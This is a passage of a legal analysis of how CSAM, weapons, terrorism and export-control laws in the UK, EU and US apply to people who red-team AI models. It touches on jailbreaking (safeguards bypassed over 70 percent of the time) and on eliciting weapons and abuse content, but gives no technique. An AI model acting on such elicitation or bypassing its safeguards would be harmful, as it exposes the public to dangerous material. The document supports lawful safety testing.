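The act allows the minister to attach conditions to an authorization but does not specify any. Conditions could apply to every tester, through the regulations, or to a single organization. The Home Office expects the conditions to be mostly technical. It has not publicly settled where testers may keep the images, how soon they must delete them, or how many people may look at them.

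The minister can charge testers fees to recover the cost of processing authorizations and monitoring compliance. A large developer would hardly notice such a fee, but it could discourage a university group or a small charity.

If a tester breaks a condition, the minister may be able to change, suspend or withdraw the authorization. The regulations can also make the breach a crime, punishable only by a fine. The Home Office defended that option in its memorandum by citing the sensitivity of the material and the seriousness of the underlying offenses.

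The act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defense. If every breach removed the defense, an employee who kept an incomplete log could be charged with making CSAM. But a tester who deliberately took images home might face only a fine if breaches never removed it. Regulations could avoid both results by removing the defense only when someone acts outside the approved purpose or copies material without permission.

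### How the November 2025 amendment widened the power

Clause 63 of the original bill contained a narrower testing power. It would have let the Secretary of State, or someone named in regulations, run tests to investigate CSAM image generators. The government replaced this part of the clause with amendments published on November 12, 2025.

Lord Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version extends to extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming. The scheme therefore covers chatbots as well as image models. The new wording also clearly covers mainstream models that were not built for abuse, and it lets the minister approve testers individually instead of naming each one in regulations.

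Supporters said the change would let companies repair models before offenders exploit them. In the House of Lords debate of November 27, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), they argued that a company could learn what its model can do, find weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs". The Briefly report linked the announcement to a rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM, from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

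Section 72 targets the kind of model that an offender has already downloaded and retrained, which a developer cannot repair because it no longer controls that copy. The act also does not require any company to apply for authorization.

### What is in force

The act became law on April 29, 2026, and its parts take effect on different dates. The power to create the testing defense took effect on June 29, but section 111 allows the minister to make regulations without requiring it or setting a deadline. A tester charged today could rely on the defense only if regulations were in place and the minister had given an authorization.

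The offense on image generators has a separate timetable. In late August 2026, the government's legislation website still listed it as not yet in force, with no start date. Under section 255 of the act, a minister chooses when most provisions begin. Ministers have since brought other parts of the act into force. Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026) describes a third set of commencement regulations, dated September 2. A company should therefore check whether section 72 is in force before it modifies a model for a test. The older offenses on making and possessing images apply in either case.

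### The position in the European Union

A 2011 EU directive sets minimum standards for criminal law on child sexual abuse, and each member state writes its own offenses to meet them. The directive covers realistic images of children who do not exist, so it applies to photorealistic AI output.

The directive only requires member states to punish people who act "without right". Under its introductory text, national law may provide a defense for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. A member state could use this to protect approved AI testers, but the directive itself does not authorize anyone. A developer in Paris needs a defense in French law, and that defense might not protect a colleague who opens the same file in Berlin.

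The directive also lets countries exempt wholly synthetic images that the maker keeps for purely private use, if there is no risk of the images spreading. A company would struggle to use this exemption, because its tests serve a business and usually involve several employees.

In February 2024 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a recast version that would cover AI-generated CSAM more explicitly. The recast would also protect organizations that work in the public interest against child sexual abuse, if national authorities have authorized them and they follow the conditions. The Commission designed this protection mainly for hotlines that receive reports of abuse images. A hotline might use it to help with testing, but a commercial developer testing its own product doesn't fit the description well. The UK power is broader in this respect because a minister can authorize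 the developer directly.

From December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act also bans certain AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, which gives developers a stronger reason to find out whether their models can produce such images. The act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so the ban itself should not stop a developer from testing an unreleased model. But testers must still obey other EU law, and the exclusion does not create a defense to national CSAM offenses.

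### Could a US company rely on a UK authorization?

A UK authorization would not protect a US company that ran the test in the United States, because Section 112 lists only UK offenses and a British minister cannot grant a defense to a US federal charge. It also would not protect a company that ran the test in France or Germany.

The company might still benefit from doing the work in Britain. Section 111 does not exclude foreign companies, so a minister could authorize a US developer or, more simply, its UK subsidiary. The team would have to keep the images in the UK, because an engineer in California who opened one remotely could commit a US offense, even if a colleague in London had made it lawfully. The London team could send back the number of failures and a description of the safeguard that needs repair.

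Moving a test out of Britain may not remove the risk under UK law, because the image-generator offense extends to companies incorporated in the UK even when they act abroad. Once the offense is in force, a British company that adapts a model for CSAM testing at an overseas office could be prosecuted in the UK. It would also have to comply with the law of the country where its staff did the work.

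## Can eliciting weapons or terrorism instructions be an offense in itself?

In the United States, getting a model to produce weapons instructions is usually not a crime. The main federal statutes punish people who have the weapon or who share the knowledge for a violent purpose, and a safety tester normally does neither. UK law is broader and can punish someone for collecting, keeping or even viewing information useful to a terrorist, so a tester there needs a reasonable excuse. A separate US export rule is the hardest to apply because it bans support for biological weapons work in broad terms.

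Possessing CSAM is an offense almost regardless of a tester's reasons for having it. But doctors, chemists and emergency planners have lawful reasons to read about poisons and pathogens, so legislators have mostly made offenses involving weapons instructions depend on what a person intends to do or knows about someone else's plans.

If a US tester gets a model to explain how to produce a toxin, saves the answer in the test log and emails it to a colleague for grading, each act needs checking against each law.

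### Biological and chemical weapons

Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013) makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". It also covers attempts, conspiracies, and knowingly helping a foreign state or any organization do these things. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

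The tester in the example has a description of a toxin but no toxin, and saving or emailing the description doesn't change that. The email would be criminal assistance only if the colleague's organization were seeking a weapon and the sender knew it. A prosecutor could argue that using a model to design a pathogen is an attempt to develop one, but would have to show that the tester wanted a weapon.

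A lesser offense in the same section carries up to 10 years in prison and does not require any plan to use a weapon. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Protective work and "bona fide research" count as peaceful purposes, and the Congressional Research Service reads the section as exempting them. Congress also said in a note to the U.S. Code that it did not intend the 1990 act to restrict peaceful scientific research.

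Section 229, the chemical weapons statute, has broader wording on assistance. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities* makes it illegal to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to do so. A violation can bring a prison sentence of any length, and life imprisonment or death if it kills someone. The Attorney General can instead seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, which requires less proof.

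This statute has no separate exemption for research because the definition of a chemical weapon already allows for it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. A parallel definition in title 22 of the U.S. Code lists peaceful research among the permitted purposes.

The tester is fairly safe even with the phrase "in any way". A model is not a "person", so prompting it cannot induce a violation, and the colleague who grades the answer is not making a weapon. If a thief later stole the log and used it, the tester would have been careless but would not have knowingly assisted the thief.

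The risk rises sharply if a team acts on the instructions in a laboratory. For example, a team might order DNA fragments that a model designed to confirm that they pass a gene-synthesis company's screening. The federal definition of a biological agent includes a synthesized component of a microorganism if the component can cause disease, so the fragments could count as a biological agent.

Some offenses involving physical pathogens and toxins, like the CSAM offenses, apply whatever the team's purpose. Knowingly possessing a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, without a required registration carries up to five years in prison. Knowingly making or possessing the smallpox virus carries at least 25 years unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services has authorized the work. That ban extends to derivatives of the main smallpox strain that contain more than 85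 percent of the virus's gene sequence. A sequence in a text file is not a virus, so an evaluation that stays on the computer should not violate these laws.

### Teaching or distributing weapons information

Section 842(p) of title 18 comes closest to regulating instructions themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces it to the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when a recipe for a similar bomb appeared on the internet within hours. The section prohibits teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Weapons of mass destruction include chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

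The act is an offense only if the person intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A conviction carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organization.

A tester who elicits instructions is receiving information, which the section does not prohibit. Storing the transcript isn't distribution, but emailing it probably is. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have treated electronic transmission as distribution under other laws, and thinks a court might extend the section to advice on where to obtain ingredients. But the tester sends the transcript so that a colleague can grade it, and neither of them is planning violence. A manager who learned that a contractor was planning an attack and kept sending that contractor transcripts would face a much greater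 legal risk.

The early Senate version would have covered anyone who knew that somebody would use the information for a federal crime. The enacted knowledge offense concerns the recipient's plans. That difference helps a team that publishes test questions while generally aware that some reader might misuse them.

Concern about free speech delayed the law across three Congresses. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The Justice Department advised that Congress could ban bomb-making instruction without violating the First Amendment. The requirement of criminal intent or knowledge made the ban easier to defend and now also protects safety testers.

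### Section 58 of the UK Terrorism Act

British law regulates the information itself. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offense to collect or record information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a record of it. In 2019 Parliament extended the offense to viewing such a record over the internet and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years.

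Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant had a terrorist purpose. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, concluded in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) that section 58 covers attack advice obtained from a generative model, even if the user never meant to act on it.

A London tester who does what the US tester did could therefore commit the offense at several points. Reading the answer online may count as viewing, saving it makes a record, and keeping the log is possession. The colleague who receives the email also possesses a record and needs an excuse. A US company that sends its London office a transcript that is lawful in the US may expose the recipient to the same offense. Specialists who write reference answers could be exposed to it before anyone runs the model.

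In Hall's account, Section 58 covers only information that is by its nature designed to give practical help to a terrorist. A worked plan for releasing a pathogen in a crowd fits that description, but a general virology question probably doesn't. Many evaluation files fall somewhere between these two examples.

Hall also thinks that a model could itself be the prohibited record if someone has specially adapted it to provide attack plans. He doubts that prosecutors could often prove possession, because most users reach a model through the internet and never hold the whole program. This difficulty would not protect a developer, who does hold it. A "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training to refuse, is still a general-purpose system and probably not specially adapted for attacks. A copy trained on weapons material to find the limits of its abilities would be much closer to meeting that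 description.

Other UK terrorism offenses are less of a concern. A person who builds a model intending it to help terrorists could be guilty of preparing terrorism or providing weapons training. But Hall concludes that a developer without that intention generally commits no offense just because others could misuse the model. He also doubts that someone who questions a general-purpose model is receiving terrorist "training", because no other person is providing the training.

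One UK offense does use the word "elicit", but it concerns information about people. Section 58A, added by *Offences relating to information about members of armed forces etc*, makes it a crime to elicit or try to elicit information of a kind likely to help a terrorist about soldiers, intelligence officers or police. A privacy test that asks a model for a real police officer's home address could therefore create a legal risk that a chemistry test would not. It is unclear whether getting information from software legally counts as "eliciting" it, but the team can avoid the question by using a fictional officer.

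### Does a company tester have a reasonable excuse?

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* has a defense for anyone with a reasonable excuse. Examples in the Act include journalism, academic research, and cases where the person did not know and had no reason to believe that the record contained the kind of information the section covers. The last example could protect an engineer who opens a mislabeled log, but it is little use to red teamers, who set out to obtain the material.

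University researchers can rely on the academic example if they possess the material for their research. It is less certain that a company employee can, because the act does not define "academic research". A confidential test that decides whether a product goes on sale is not academic in the usual sense, even if the person running it has a doctorate and later publishes a paper.

The employee does not have to fit that example, however, because the act's list is expressly not exhaustive. Testing a model to prevent terrorist misuse is a strong candidate for a reasonable excuse. A company tester is therefore probably protected while following an approved plan and keeping only what the test needs. An employee who takes transcripts home, or keeps collecting attack plans after the test ends, would have a much weaker claim.

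Two procedural rules in the same act reduce the risk. Under section 118, a defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the excuse, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In England and Wales, section 117 generally requires the Director of Public Prosecutions to approve a prosecution before it can start. These rules make a conviction for a well-documented safety test unlikely, but they do not prevent an arrest or the seizure of a company's computers.

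Police and prosecutors often use Britain's terrorism laws. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) reports that prosecutions rose to one of the highest levels on record, mostly for offenses involving documents and banned organizations, and that conviction rates were consistently high. It would therefore be risky to assume that section 58 is not enforced, although these figures do not show that safety testers are likely to be prosecuted. The new UK testing defense for CSAM and other sexual material does not cover terrorism offenses.

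### The US export rule on supporting weapons work

Section 744.6 of the EAR (*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, Code of Federal Regulations) prohibits a US person from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a license from BIS, even if that person shares no controlled information. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" that work.

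"US person" has a broader meaning under this rule than in decisions about access to controlled information. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, the term includes US companies, their foreign branches and anyone physically in the United States. A British red teamer working in San Francisco must therefore follow the rule, even though sharing controlled information with her may count as an export to the UK.

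CSET also points out that "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and that people cannot escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. Section 744.6 restricts a person's activity, so it applies even when the information involved is already public. A team that has confirmed that every sentence in a transcript comes from published papers must still consider it.

The wording used to be narrower. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the ban covered services that a person knew "will directly assist" in chemical or biological weapons work, a description that a safety test would almost never have met. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) rewrote the section in January 2021 to implement an export control law that Congress passed in 2018.

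Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish testing a model from developing a weapon, and add that work to prevent misuse should not count as helping the people it aims to stop. They are probably right that good-faith testing falls outside the rule, but the rule depends on what a person knows and has no exception for good motives. A stronger reason than good faith is that "support" must assist or benefit actual weapons work, and in an ordinary evaluation nobody is designing a weapon.

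That reasoning applies to all three acts in the original example. Eliciting the toxin instructions tests the model, storing them preserves evidence of a failure, and sending them to a grader helps the company judge the risk. The argument is weaker if the test creates something useful to a weapons maker, such as a model trained to design pathogens better. Even then, an offense would require the team to know that its work may help an actual weapons effort, but the team would find it harder to explain why the danger had not occurred to it.

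The rest of section 744.6 gives testers some reason for caution. BIS wrote exclusions for published information, clerical work and US law enforcement and intelligence operations, but they apply only to controls on advanced computer chips. The ban on supporting biological weapons has no such exclusions, and none of the EAR's license exceptions apply to it. A lawyer could reasonably infer that BIS chose not to exclude harmless activities from this ban. BIS may notify a person that an activity requires a license, but the absence of a notice does not excuse a violation.

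Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want BIS to confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations do not need a license under this rule. They also want BIS to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear testing at the same time, since developers usually run these evaluations together.

Applying for a license would be an awkward substitute. BIS must refuse an application if the support would make a "material contribution" to weapons work. A safety team would have to argue that its test contributes nothing important to a weapon, which is also its main reason for thinking it needs no license. A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion instead, but the answer may come too late for a test lasting a few weeks.

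BIS does not appear to have answered publicly. The version of section 744.6 in force on August 13, 2026 had no exception for AI evaluations, and BIS had last amended it in January 2025, before Bloomfield and his colleagues made their request. BIS could have advised a company privately, but that would not settle the question for other testers.

| Offense or rule | Required intent | Available defense | Remaining doubt for testers |
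|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175 | Knowingly developing or possessing an agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or in a type or quantity without a peaceful justification | Protective work, bona fide research or another peaceful purpose | Little for text; more if the team makes or orders biological material |
| Chemical weapons, 18 U.S.C. 229 | Knowingly developing or possessing a chemical weapon, or helping someone else do so | A permitted purpose, with a suitable type and quantity of chemical | Little for text; a court could read "assist" broadly |
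| Weapons instruction, 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Intending a violent federal crime, or knowing that the recipient plans one | No special research defense; a tester without that intent or knowledge commits no offense | What the sender knows about a recipient's plans |
| Terrorist information, section 58 of the UK Terrorism Act 2000 | No terrorist purpose needed | Reasonable excuse, including academic research | Whether a court would accept a company's safety test as a reasonable excuse |
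| Support for weapons work, EAR section 744.6 | Knowing that a service may assist or benefit chemical or biological weapons work | A BIS license; no exception for testing | Whether BIS would treat eliciting a weapon design as support |

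## When is chemical or biological knowledge in a test export-controlled?

A test file falls under export controls if it contains information that is needed to make a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical and is not already public. Most test material does not meet both conditions. Scores, refusals and questions about how a disease spreads do not help anyone make a listed item, and much of what a model writes is already public. The files that meet both conditions tend to be the ones a safety team most needs to discuss, such as an expert's answer key or the transcript of a successful red-team session.

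Export lawyers use "classification" to mean working out which rule covers an item. The term is unrelated to government secrecy here. The process has four steps, and a tester's motives don't affect any of them.

### Classifying a file

The team first identifies the item that the information is about. The Commerce Control List, part of the EAR, gives each kind of item a five-character code. Kansas State University's *Controlled Chemicals, Microorganisms, & Toxins* describes entry 1C350 as chemicals that may serve as precursors for toxic chemical agents, and entry 1C351 as human and animal pathogens and toxins. The University of Alabama's *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals* shows that these and neighboring entries include ricin, Ebola virus, rabies, several diseases of rice, and genetic elements that code for genes specific to listed viruses. A test in which a model designs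 DNA may therefore concern a listed item even if the answer never names a whole virus. The chemical and biological controls also cover equipment, including some industrial valves, according to eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

The entries change from time to time. Most of them come from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons items. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) sets out revisions agreed at the group's 2023 meeting, mostly to 1C350 and 1C351. In an earlier rule, BIS added 24 precursor chemicals to 1C350 and noted that related technology could become controlled as a result. A team that reuses an old answer key should check it against the current list.

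The next step is to ask whether the information is "required" for the item. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* quotes the governing rule, which controls technology required for the development, production or use of a listed item, as each category of the list provides. The main entry for pathogens, toxins and precursors, 1E001, covers development and production. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2023) links both 1E001 and 1E351, which covers disposal, to the pathogens and toxins in 1C351.

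The EAR define "required" technology as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for an item's controlled characteristics. Advice on keeping a laboratory clean would help someone grow a listed bacterium, but it would help equally with thousands of harmless ones, so it probably falls outside 1E001. A step that makes sense only for the listed bacterium is probably controlled. General techniques that a specialist has adapted to the listed bacterium are harder to classify, and two competent experts could disagree about the same paragraph.

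If the information passes that test, the team checks whether an exclusion applies, usually because the information is public or comes from open research. The EAR and the ITAR define these exclusions differently, so a team that doesn't yet know which regulations govern a file has to check both.

The last step is to decide whether the EAR or the ITAR applies, although the EAR's own instructions tell exporters to check the ITAR's list first. That list is the US Munitions List, and its Category XIV covers chemical and biological weapons. In the eCFR text, Category XIV names blister agents, incapacitating agents and nerve agents such as sarin. It also covers other chemical warfare agents "adapted for use in war". Selecting a chemical to cause more casualties counts as adapting it, even if nobody modifies it. The category expressly excludes chlorine and phosgene, which armies used in the First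 World War and industry now uses in bulk.

Altering a biological agent can move it from one set of regulations to the other. Anthrax bacteria in their natural form fall under 1C351, but they fall under Category XIV if someone has genetically modified them in a way likely to make them survive longer outdoors or defeat detection, protective equipment, immunity or medical treatment. According to the University of Alabama's list, this rule applies to 12 organisms or groups of organisms. Category XIV also covers agents from the EAR lists that someone has physically prepared in certain ways so that they spread better, last longer or defeat defenses.

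A single transcript can therefore fall under both the EAR and the ITAR. A red teamer may begin by asking how to grow a listed bacterium, which falls under the EAR, and by the tenth prompt be discussing a militarized version, which falls under the ITAR. Instructions for using a weapon also matter more under the ITAR. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* includes information required to operate, test or maintain a military item, as well as to design or produce one. Until someone has separated the passages, it is safer to handle the whole transcript under the stricter rules.

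### When is information already public?

Technology that is "published" falls outside the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", which CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34 Public domain* defines through a list of channels that includes bookstores, libraries and patents. Other public releases count only after the responsible government department has approved them.

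| Source of the information | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Counts as publication | Not named; other public releases need government approval |
| Open conference | Counts | Counts if it takes place in the United States |
| Paper submitted to a journal | Counts if the author intends the information to become public | Submission is not on the list |
| Teaching | Excludes what academic institutions teach in catalog courses | Excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities |
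| Open research | Can take place at a company | Only at accredited US institutions of higher learning |

Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* describes the EAR's exclusion for teaching, along with one for published patents. The ITAR's teaching rule has a similar purpose, but it depends on how general the information is rather than on how an institution released it. An advanced course could therefore qualify under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

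Websites matter most for AI because models learn so much from them, but the ITAR are least clear about them. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts websites that anyone can open as public domain, but the regulation does not name them. A lawyer could defend the university's reading by comparing an open website to a library or an unrestricted subscription, both of which the regulation lists. DDTC could reply that posting something online is a public release like any other and needs approval. An evaluation team can avoid the argument if it finds the same information in a library book or a patent.

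Section 734.7 has only two exceptions to the exclusion for public information, one for certain encryption software and one for files that let a machine make firearm parts. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* therefore probably overstates the law when it warns researchers that the exclusion does not apply if there is reason to believe the information may serve weapons of mass destruction. Under that rule, CBRN testers could hardly ever rely on public sources. The university's caution is still reasonable in practice, because the separate ban on supporting weapons work in section 744.6 can apply to public information.

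### Why confidential results usually stay controlled

A safety team that keeps its results secret usually loses both of the EAR's exclusions, for published information and for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* limits the second exclusion to research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Once a company decides to restrict its results, any technology in them becomes subject to the EAR, even if the project began as open research.

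Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* preserves some questions and answers that BIS has since removed from the regulations. According to one answer, a researcher needed no license to publish results, but "the result would be different" if an employer or sponsor restricted publication. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* similarly warns the lab's staff that signing a confidentiality agreement about research, or letting a sponsor decide which results to publish, can bring the research under export controls. AI companies routinely ask outside testers to sign confidentiality agreements.

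A sponsor can check a paper before publication to make sure it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without disqualifying it. SecureBio's practice of letting a developer mark confidential business information for redaction looks much like the check for proprietary information. But if anyone removes a passage because it would help a weapons maker, that passage no longer qualifies.

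The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a team gives its researchers a controlled answer key, the key stays controlled even if they publish everything they learn from it.

A private company is even less able to claim fundamental research under the ITAR than under the EAR. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* explains that the EAR allow fundamental research outside universities, but the ITAR limit it to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, considers itself a university for this purpose because the University of California manages it. An AI developer can't make a comparable argument. Its academic partners could still qualify for their own work, as long as they accept no restrictions on publishing it.

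Read literally, the EAR would let a company remove a dangerous answer from export control by posting it on a public website. That would be reckless, and it could violate the ITAR if the answer were technical data. The exclusions protect open science but don't cover results that researchers withhold for the public's safety. Voluntary review by the US government before publication helps a little, because research released in line with that review still counts as intended for publication. However, the review doesn't exempt any pages that the reviewers ask the team to withhold.

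### Can a model trained on public text produce controlled information?

A model's output can contain controlled technology even if the model was trained only on public sources, because the definitions depend on what the information is. Similarly, a chemist who learned everything from library books could still write a manual that contains controlled technology.

The argument in Just Security that models create new information from scattered facts is convincing when a model extrapolates beyond its sources, but less so when it only organizes them, because a specialist may learn nothing new from a different arrangement of public facts.

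Neither exclusion mentions compilations, whereas US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the separate facts do not. A developer's lawyer could argue that BIS and DDTC would have written a similar clause if they had wanted to control compilations. The government could answer that it did not need one, because an unpublished method is not available to the public, even if every fact behind it is.

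Paraphrasing, translating or summarizing a published protocol clearly only restates it, because the exclusion covers the technology itself and not a particular wording. Putting two published steps in their obvious order probably adds no new information either. If the model supplies a correct value that none of the sources gives, the output contains new information on almost any reading of the exclusion.

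It is difficult to decide whether an answer is controlled when the model selects among published methods. Suppose the literature describes several methods, most of which fail, and the model picks the one that works. Every method is public, but an amateur may not know which one to use. The same difficulty arises when the model resolves a contradiction between two papers. A careful lawyer would probably advise treating such an answer as controlled, but a court might not agree.

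To help decide whether an output is new or restates public information, a team can give a specialist the public sources and ask whether they contain every step at the same level of detail and whether anyone has publicly connected the steps. If both are true, the output is probably a restatement. If the specialist needs private experience or a new experiment to get from the sources to the answer, the output is probably new. No regulation prescribes this check, but it follows the wording of the exclusions and leaves a record that the company could show an investigator.

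An incorrect step cannot be required to produce anything, so a transcript full of invented figures may contain less controlled information than it appears to. If an expert has corrected the errors, the corrections may be the most clearly controlled part of the file.

### What the Law Reform Institute's test shows

The main published evidence that models produce controlled information in practice is a Law Reform Institute test in which public models from four US developers all produced what an expert judged to be likely ITAR technical data. The expert's earlier work for DDTC gives that judgment some weight.

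It is weaker evidence about chemical and biological tests. The institute looked for ITAR technical data, which does not include the ordinary production know-how that the EAR cover. Because it kept the weapons categories secret, readers cannot know whether Category XIV was among them. Just Security does not report how many questions the institute asked, what share of the answers counted as technical data, or how the expert ruled out information already in the public domain. A developer would probably contest the public-domain judgment first.

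Other features of the test suggest that it understates the problem. The institute did not use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while Just Security cites research in which professional red teamers bypassed safeguards more than 70 percent of the time. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. It seems that some models could produce controlled military information before the current generation, but that nobody has published a measurement of how often they do so in chemistry or biology.

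### Who is the exporter when a model answers?

Liability falls on the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. The ITAR do not define the term, but generally use it to mean whoever controls the export and has to obtain authorization.

Just Security concludes that when a foreign user gets controlled information from a hosted model, the exporter is most likely the company that developed and deployed it. The user cannot be the exporter because they receive the information. The company decides who may use the model and which safeguards to install, even if it cannot fully control individual answers. It could still be civilly liable if the user got the information through a jailbreak.

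A developer could object that it did not choose the question, know the answer or decide to send that information anywhere. It might compare itself to a business that rents out computers, which does not ordinarily choose what its customers calculate. The comparison has some force, but the developer also trains the model that writes the answer. Just Security's view is the safer one to plan around until an agency or court decides.

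The dispute matters less in a closed test, because the developer usually runs the model and chooses the testers. That makes the developer the obvious exporter if the model shows controlled information to a foreign tester, even one in the United States. If a US contractor then emails the model's answer to a colleague abroad, the contractor is the exporter of that email, just as an engineer who sends technical drawings overseas would be.

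Just Security's analysis does not cover open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. When a laboratory runs such a model on its own computers, the developer has no control over who sees the answers, so the laboratory is more naturally seen as the exporter of anything it shares.

### Three files from one evaluation

Suppose a US company tests its model with questions about a toxin on the 1C351 list. One multiple-choice question is about the toxin's effects on the human body, and the answer comes from a standard textbook. Information about these effects is not required to develop or produce the toxin, so 1E001 does not apply. Even a basic fact about production would count as published if the textbook is in public libraries. Marking the test file "confidential" does not change this, because copying a public fact into a secret document does not make the fact private.

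The second file is an answer key that the company commissioned from an expert. It explains how to produce the toxin and includes unpublished practical advice from the expert's own work. This is close to a central example of what 1E001 covers. Because the company keeps the key secret, neither the exclusion for published information nor the one for fundamental research applies. The EAR covers ordinary production know-how, but the ITAR would cover a passage on preparing the toxin as a weapon in one of the ways that Category XIV describes.

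Parts of that key may still be free of control. If the expert took half of the steps from open journals and cited them, those steps remain published even though the rest of the file is controlled. Citations for every step would make a key much easier to classify and would show which sentences depend on the expert's private knowledge.

The third file is a model's answer to the same question, written after the model searched several published papers. If a specialist can trace every step to those papers and the answer only summarizes them, the company has a good case that the EAR do not apply. It should check the ITAR separately if any source appeared only on a website and the answer touches on weaponization. If the model corrected one of the papers or filled a gap between them, the company should treat the answer like the expert's key. If the model only chose well among published methods, lawyers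 could reasonably disagree, and a cautious company would restrict the file while it seeks advice.

A British team could reach a different result with the same files. In *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, the barrister Azman argues that UK licensing can depend on what an AI system is technically able to do and on whether the exporter knows or suspects that someone could use the system's answers in a weapons of mass destruction program. The team would therefore have to consider the recipient's likely plans as well as the files' contents.

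### What BIS and DDTC have decided

In December 2025 Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking both agencies for guidance on biosecurity tests. As of August 2026, neither the EAR definition of "published" nor the ITAR definition of technical data mentioned AI. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models, which is different from classifying a model's answers. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this as the first time export controls were used this way on frontier models.

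Just Security recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that no filter will catch every controlled answer, and consider whether foreign models can provide the same information. The EAR already allow BIS to relax controls on items that are available abroad, but BIS must decide this for specific items. A tester cannot send a controlled answer overseas just because they think a Chinese model would have given a similar one.

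A company unsure of a file's export-control status can ask DDTC to determine whether the ITAR cover it, or ask BIS for a formal classification under the EAR. For either request, the company has to describe the sensitive content in detail. The agency's decision would also apply only to that file, while a single red-team session can produce hundreds of model answers whose status is also uncertain.

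## Which staff and contractors may see export-controlled test material?

Whether a colleague may read an export-controlled test file depends largely on their citizenship and location. Expertise and a signed confidentiality agreement don't change this. Inside the United States, citizens and permanent residents can read files controlled under either the EAR or the ITAR. A British or German biologist can read most EAR-controlled files on pathogens without a license, but needs the State Department's authorization for almost anything under the ITAR. This difference matters a great deal to the debate over whether export law obstructs safety testing.

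### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending controlled technology out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing it to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export" because the law treats the information as having gone to that person's country. The ITAR have a matching rule for technical data.

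People can release controlled information by showing or describing it, without handing over a file. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56*, a copy of the ITAR rule, counts spoken and written exchanges as releases, along with any inspection of an item that reveals technical data. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists emails, video sessions and cloud downloads as ways to export something. During an evaluation, a grader who shares her screen on a call could release controlled information to everyone watching, and a red teamer could release it by describing the model's answer in casual conversation.

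Information is exported only if it reaches the foreign person, so a transcript that a foreign engineer could have opened but never did has probably not been exported. The company would have to prove that he never opened it, which is hard if access to the folder wasn't logged. The ITAR are stricter about passwords and decryption keys. A company needs authorization before it gives a foreign person one that would unlock encrypted technical data, even if he never reads the data.

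Neither set of regulations restricts the sharing of controlled information between US persons in the United States. A team of US persons who all work in the United States, whether at home or in an office, therefore needs no export license to share its results internally.

### How the regulations determine a person's country

Under the ITAR, permanent residents and protected individuals, such as refugees and people granted asylum, are not foreign persons (eCFR, *§ 120.63 Foreign person*). The same is true under the EAR. People on temporary work or student visas are foreign persons however long they have lived in the country. A researcher from India with a green card can therefore read a controlled transcript, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa may need a license.

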